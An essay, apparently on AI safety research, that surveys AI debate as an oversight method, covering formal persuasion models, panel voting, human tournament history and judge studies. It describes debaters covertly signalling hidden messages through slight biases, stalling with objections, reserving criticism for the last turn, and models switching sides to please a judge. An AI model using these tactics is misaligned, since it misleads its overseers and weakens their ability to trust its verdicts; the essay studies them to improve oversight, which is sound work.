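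Suppose a rocket is ready to launch only if it has passed three safety checks. The judge thinks each check is as likely to have failed as passed, so she starts out 12.5% confident that the rocket is ready. In fact it has passed all three. Ana argues that it is ready and Ben argues that it isn't. If they have one turn each, Ana reveals that the first check passed, which raises the judge's confidence to 25%, and Ben mentions the colour of the paint, which is irrelevant. Ben wins because the judge still thinks the rocket is probably not ready, though he has said nothing false about its features. With two turns each, the judge ends at 50%. With three, Ana can reveal all the checks, and the judge becomes certain that the rocket is ready.

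If the debaters can choose any answer, the most persuasive one is the belief the judge will hold at the end of a well-played debate. In this example it is 25%, 50% or 100%, depending on the number of turns. Kovařík and Carey prove that the accurate answer is the most persuasive if the question depends on no more than *N* features, since either debater can then reveal everything relevant without help. If the question depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

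The example also shows how a question can be unfair to one side. Ana needs three turns to prove that the rocket is ready, but if a check had failed, Ben would have needed only one turn to prove that it wasn't.

A human judge might do better than the one in the model, who never considers why a debater chose to reveal a particular fact. Ben could have won by naming a failed check, so a shrewd judge would wonder why he talked about paint instead. Michael and colleagues suggested that something similar happened in their story debates, where claims became more credible when a well-informed opponent couldn't refute them.

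Debates on other questions can fail in different ways. For example, a lamp might have several switches, each of which turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. A judge who knows the position of every switch but one still can't tell whether the lamp is on. If neither debater has enough turns to reveal every switch, the most persuasive answer is that there is a 50% chance the lamp is on, which is always wrong because the lamp is either on or off. If the judge expects nearly all the switches to be off when they are really on, each switch revealed makes the judge reverse their answer with great confidence, so the last speaker has a huge advantage.

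A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater must then use a turn to explain the solution, as the debater for Bali did when the opponent brought up the traveller's passport. One objection may take several turns to answer, and the judge may lose patience before the answer is complete.

Kovařík and Carey derive a practical warning sign from the model. If changing the speaking order greatly changes the result, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Developers could run this test on questions whose answers nobody knows, although passing it wouldn't prove the verdicts right.

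### Short debates and long arguments

Some decisions involve weighing up separate pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey model these as independent pieces of evidence, and speaking order then makes no difference. The mathematics is simplest in log-odds. If the judge gives an answer probability *p*, its log-odds are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is zero at 50% and positive above it. Each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

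final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence revealed for − evidence revealed against

Suppose the judge starts at 50%. Ten minor points support an answer, each worth 0.5 in log-odds, and two dramatic points count against it, each worth 1.5. All the evidence adds up to 5 − 3 = 2, so the answer is 88% likely to be true. But if each debater has only two turns and makes one point per turn, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, and the judge gives the answer a probability of 12%. The side with the minor points needs six turns to bring the judge back to 50%. A short debate can therefore favour a false answer supported by a few striking points, even if the judge weighs every point correctly.

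Fewer turns are enough when most of the relevant facts have little effect on the answer. Suppose one feature can change the answer by at most a half, the next by at most a quarter, and so on. Kovařík and Carey show that 16 turns each would then bring the most persuasive answer to within about 6 percentage points of the truth, even with infinitely many features and only one binary digit of a feature revealed per turn.

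Real debaters can also make broad claims, such as "this patch of the photograph is a dog's ear", and an opponent can later catch them in a contradiction. Kovařík and Carey think this could make debate much more efficient than their model implies. But real judges may start with false beliefs, and debaters may try threats or bribery. The model is best used to identify kinds of questions that would be hard to debate, not to predict how often judges will be right.

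### A correct verdict is not the whole effect

A judge can reach the right verdict and still pick up a false belief about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe. Many true facts would show this, so a debater who also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage can choose the facts that hint at it. If the real cause is a design fault, the judge will be right to close the bridge but may blame the wrong people.

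Holland and colleagues prove a narrower result. They study a form of debate in which one debater works through a long calculation and reports a probability at each step, and the opponent can challenge any report. The judge tests a challenged report by taking samples, and so has to tolerate small errors. This lets the debater shift every report slightly up or down to signal one of two hidden messages. If each shift has size Δ and there are *T* steps, the information leaked through the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until it levels off.

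A small enough push hardly changes the debater's chance of winning. The proof guarantees this only for pushes below a threshold of at most 1/2,400, and at that size the signal would take millions of steps to build up. Holland and colleagues measure how much a transcript reveals, not whether it leads a judge to believe anything false, and they tested no human judges. Their proof shows that rewarding correct verdicts leaves debaters some freedom, but not that people would be misled by how debaters used it.

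As a partial remedy, they also propose letting the opponent challenge the average of many recent reports as well as single ones. Averaging over 100 reports lets the judge detect a steady push about a tenth as large as the smallest it could detect in a single report. A debater who kept pushing by a detectable amount would win at most once in 150 debates. However, the judge would have to do more checking.

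Experiments with known answers haven't measured this kind of harm. Michael and colleagues, for example, scored their judges only on the question being debated. Researchers could easily add a few questions about related facts that didn't affect the verdict, and see whether a debater with a hidden aim had changed the judge's answers.

### Adding up truth, skill and presentation

Human judges respond to more than evidence, and a simple model can show how much this might matter. It adds three influences on the log-odds scale:

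ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *t* + *s* + *r*

Here *p* is the probability that the honest side wins, *t* is the truth advantage in log-odds, *s* is the honest debater's lead in skill and *r* is its lead in presentation. *s* is negative if the dishonest debater is more skilled, and *r* is negative if the dishonest debater presents its case better.

Suppose the honest side wins 60% of debates when skill and presentation are equal, which corresponds to *t* = 0.405. If the dishonest side gains a presentation advantage of 0.35, the total drops to 0.055 and the honest side wins only about 51% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but 0.35 is realistic because it is close to the average effect of the styles that Liu and colleagues tested. A skill gap of 100 Elo points equals 0.576 on the same scale.

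| Situation | Total log-odds | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal skill and presentation | 0.405 | 60% |
| Honest side presents better | 0.755 | 68% |
| Dishonest side presents better | 0.055 | 51% |
| Dishonest side presents better and is 100 Elo points stronger | −0.521 | 37% |

A disadvantage in presentation lowers the honest side's win rate less when the truth advantage is large. The honest side won 84% of Michael and colleagues' debates, and a loss of 0.35 in log-odds would reduce that only to 79%.

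It also does little harm if each side is equally likely to have the better presentation. The honest side would then win 68% of the debates in which it presents better and 51% of the others, for an average of just under 60%. The harm could be greater if false answers are systematically presented better, perhaps because a debater with weak evidence has more reason to work on style.

The model is too simple in treating the truth advantage as fixed. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage grew as both debaters became more persuasive, so the debaters' overall skill can matter as well as the gap in skill between them.

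### Why more judges may not help

If one judge is right 60% of the time, an obvious remedy is to ask several. With five judges who err independently, the probability that at least three are right is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

where *p* is now the accuracy of one judge. At 60%, the majority is right 68% of the time. But at 41%, the majority is right only 33% of the time, so voting makes bad judges worse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, makes the same point with Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes.

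Judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. They read the same transcript, so if the honest debater forgot the best evidence, every judge is missing it. They may also share a prejudice or misunderstand the same word. Suppose that on half the questions each judge has an 80% chance of being right, and on the other half, where something in the debate misleads people, only 40%. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but a panel gains much less:

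| Accuracy of each judge | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 60% | 63% | 51% |
| 41% on every question | 41% | 33% | 3% |

When half the questions are easy and half are misleading, a panel of 101 judges is less accurate than one judge, because it almost always gets the easy ones right and the misleading ones wrong. Its verdicts would also look very reliable, since a second panel would nearly always agree with the first.

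The simulated three-judge panels that Carro and colleagues studied were right 62.5% of the time under a simple majority. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy, about 59%, would be right 63% of the time. The close match is encouraging because it suggests the judges' errors were largely independent, but 72 panels are too few to rule out substantial shared error. Developers could reduce shared error by running several debates on a question and giving each judge a different one. This would help when a debater forgets evidence in one debate, but not when all the judges have the same prejudice.

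### Debaters who choose their answers

Tournament organisers assign sides, whereas debaters in the 2018 proposal choose their answers. Assigning sides ensures that somebody argues for the correct answer if it is one of the two, though it seems less honest. Debaters who choose freely may both give the answer that the judge wants to hear, and then nobody challenges it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested which side language models choose. They asked four models 300 questions of morality and opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs, though they call the method relatively weak.

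Each model then chose a side to defend before a judge whose description suggested the opposite opinion. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. If more capable systems behave the same way, letting debaters choose their side will not make them argue for what they believe.

The debates themselves look more favourable to honesty. An AI judge told to be objective decided each one, and all four models were more persuasive when defending their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues think this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Human debaters who believed in their side also scored slightly higher in Schwardmann and colleagues' tournaments, though that result could be due to chance.

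But the AI judge may simply have shared the models' opinions. Many of the questions have a conventional answer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. The debaters probably gave that answer, and the judge probably preferred it too. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues also infer that the judge's existing beliefs mattered a lot.

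A separate comparison makes the result harder to interpret. Another model, GPT-5, read pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. It tended to rate the arguments *against* the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though these were not the ones that tended to win. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and can lead them to tell more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether this applies to AI. Or perhaps an unpopular position just needs a more careful argument.

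The second speaker also had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings when debaters took turns. Under Kovařík and Carey's test, this advantage is a reason to distrust the verdicts.

### Questions of value

The questions in the 2025 experiment, like tournament motions, had no answer key, so its findings can carry over to AI debates about values only as findings about persuasion. Applying findings from factual debates to moral ones is also risky. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), on training models with feedback from an AI judge, warns that plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones on subjective questions than in mathematics.

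Sometimes part of the right answer is known even on a question of value. Irving and Askell suggest using an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers about 5,000 résumés that were identical except for names that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves the job, but most people agree that the name shouldn't affect the decision. Researchers could hold debates about such résumés and see whether the gap between the two groups shrinks. The gap might grow if judges accept coded versions of the same prejudice.

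### Sources, speech and text

A judge must have something to check. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. One says heads and the other tails, and no argument can help the judge decide. Policy debate uses written sources, so it is a better guide than British Parliamentary debate to AI debates that use documents. AI debate can also improve on the tournament rules by having software check quotations, so that the honest debater doesn't have to risk a formal protest.

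Findings about delivery are less likely to carry over to written AI debates. Sen, Naven and colleagues (2021) analysed 717 six-minute speeches by 140 debaters at the 2019 North American university championships. Their model predicted expert judges' scores best when it combined facial expression, voice and words. Even experts' scores seem to be related to things a transcript leaves out, although good speakers may also have better arguments. Removing the face and voice takes away one source of error but leaves others, such as jargon and length.

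Text also removes signs that can help the honest side. In the debates about cat and dog photographs, Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could ask each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player could do this easily. A human liar would struggle to invent details that fast, but an AI system might not. If the honest side wins because people are slow to invent lies, that gives little reason to expect the same result with AI.

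### Equal debaters and a weaker judge

Tournament teams differ in skill, but using the same AI system on both sides should bring the skill difference, *s* in the log-odds model, close to zero. One side may still have a harder task than the other, as in the rocket example with Ana and Ben. This problem is more serious with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that the honest side can't find.

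Matching the debaters also doesn't narrow the gap in strength between them and the judge. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how well weaker systems could oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate and the party game Mafia. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but the success rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. Tournaments offer little evidence about such a gap because adjudicators are often former debaters who could have given similar speeches.

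There is also little reason to assume that an honest system will quickly learn to explain itself to a much weaker judge. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic with access to the right answer improved only slowly at convincing the judge of it. The judge was an AI model similar in design to the debaters, so the results with a human judge could be quite different.

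### What competition did to debating

American school debating shows what can happen when people spend decades looking for ways to win. McCordick (2017), a former high-school debater, describes how policy debate changed as it grew popular. Judges treated any unanswered argument as true, however silly it was, so teams had an incentive to make more arguments than their opponents could answer in the time allowed. They learned to talk at over 300 words a minute, a technique known as "spreading", which fits more than 2,400 words into an eight-minute speech.

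The same incentive led to bizarre arguments. A claim that a new retirement programme would start a nuclear war could decide the debate if the opponent ran out of time to reply. Each rule is reasonable on its own, since judges shouldn't make up replies for a team and speeches have to end at some point, but together they reward the stalling strategy that Kovařík and Carey describe.

Sponsors twice tried to solve the problem with a new format. In 1979, an executive of Phillips Petroleum, which sponsored the national schools league, watched a championship debate and couldn't understand it. His complaint led to Lincoln-Douglas debate, which was supposed to be about values and persuasive speaking. Before long its speakers were also talking faster and reading out more evidence, and some refused to debate the topic at all. In 2002, Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pushed for a plain-spoken format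 that any reasonably informed person could judge, which became Public Forum. By 2017, McCordick thought Public Forum was still the easiest format to follow, but that it too had become much faster and more crowded with evidence.

This is one debater's account, and not everyone agrees that speed wins debates. Researchers tested whether fast speech, large amounts of evidence and jargon led to success at tournaments, and found no support for any of the three. Debaters may copy the habits of champions who win for other reasons. The drift also depended on judges, many of whom had been debaters and had learned to follow the style.

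Developers of AI debate could prevent that part of the drift by always using ordinary people as judges, but a judge who never changes is easier to study and exploit. Students have a few years to learn what works before a new group has to start again. An AI system can practise against itself in far more debates than any student and keep whatever it learns. The pressure to win by tricks is therefore probably stronger in AI debate than the drift of school formats suggests, unless the rules or the judge's training make the tricks stop working.

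### Should AI debate borrow tournament rules?

In 2026, a former policy debater argued on the online forum LessWrong that AI debate researchers were neglecting the rules of human debating. The debater was responding to work on a procedure in which one AI system proposes an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides. The critic had learned to save its best criticism for the last turn, when nobody could reply to it.

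In policy debate, each of the four speakers gives a long opening speech and then a shorter rebuttal, in which new arguments aren't allowed. The sides also switch order before the rebuttals, so the team proposing the policy speaks both first and last. The author thought AI debate could adopt these rules along with cross-examination, and give each role to a separate system.

Two experienced debaters who now work on AI debate were less enthusiastic. One, who had won the world's biggest debating tournament and chaired its final as a judge a year later, thought that human formats teach more about how debate fails than about what it could achieve. Human debaters pick up phrases such as "structural reasons" and use them incorrectly because judges reward them, and the former champion had seen similar behaviour in a few experiments with AI. AI debaters also tend to agree with each other too readily,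 but training them to act like aggressive human debaters might make them unpleasant or deceptive outside debates.

The champion also objected that separate roles make self-play harder and the game harder to analyse mathematically, so any extra role needs a good justification.

The other researcher, once a highly ranked Lincoln-Douglas debater, pointed to a difference in purpose. Human debaters must present their whole case in the opening speech. In theory, AI debate can handle arguments too large for anyone to write out, because the debaters follow only one branch of the argument. Requiring complete opening speeches would limit AI debate to roughly the questions that a judge could settle by checking one written proof, with some random sampling. That is probably a much smaller class than the PSPACE problems in Irving and colleagues' original argument.

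Yet this researcher also suggested a rule very close to the one in policy debate. In debates with full written speeches, each side would have to set out its case at the start, and later arguments would have to answer something new. The judge would ignore a criticism the critic could have made earlier. In debates that follow one branch at a time, a debater could instead give up some of its reward for another round to answer a last-minute attack.

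They disagreed mainly about how much more there is to learn from tournaments, and less about particular rules. The original author accepted the point about competitive pressure, but saw the failures of existing formats as a reason to refine their rules rather than return to simpler ones. The history of school debating gives some support to both positions, since new rules made debates easier to follow until competitors adapted to them. A rule borrowed from tournaments is worth testing against AI debaters that have had time to look for ways around it.

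### Learning about judges from human debaters

In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed that researchers study the judge before AI was good enough to debate, by having people play the debaters. AI can now argue fluently, so researchers no longer need people to stand in for it. Their more lasting reason is that AI debate would also use human judges, who will not change with each generation of AI as the debaters will.

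One test is whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. This is stricter than asking whether honest debaters usually win. If an experimenter picks debaters at random, honesty may win only because the liars are inexperienced. The experimenter therefore has to train debaters, let them practise against each other and keep the best ones. Even then, there may be a better way of lying that nobody has found, so human experiments are more convincing when they show that judges can be fooled than when they show that judges were right.

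Two informal debates at OpenAI suggest that the outcome can depend heavily on the procedure. In both, experts in computer science argued before people who didn't know the subject. In the first, the judge said little and had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding and so never corrected it, and the judge chose the liar. In the second, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain type of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who later read the transcript all identified the honest expert. Because the two debates were about different questions, they can't show that letting the judge ask questions made the difference, but it would be easy to test this properly.

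Irving and Askell also want to know whether good judges can be found and trained. They compare such judges to "superforecasters", the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's research who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for at least a year. "Superjudges" would be most useful if their skill carried over from one subject to another, because nobody could check their accuracy on the questions AI debate is meant for. Researchers could test this by, for example, choosing the people who best judge debates about stories and having them judge debates about physics.

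Comparisons between procedures may carry over better than accuracy figures. Judges who are right 84% of the time about short stories may do much better or worse when an advanced system argues about medicine. But if judges who can ask questions are more accurate than those who can't, across several subjects and with increasingly skilled debaters, developers would have good reason to allow questions, even without knowing how accurate the judges will be.
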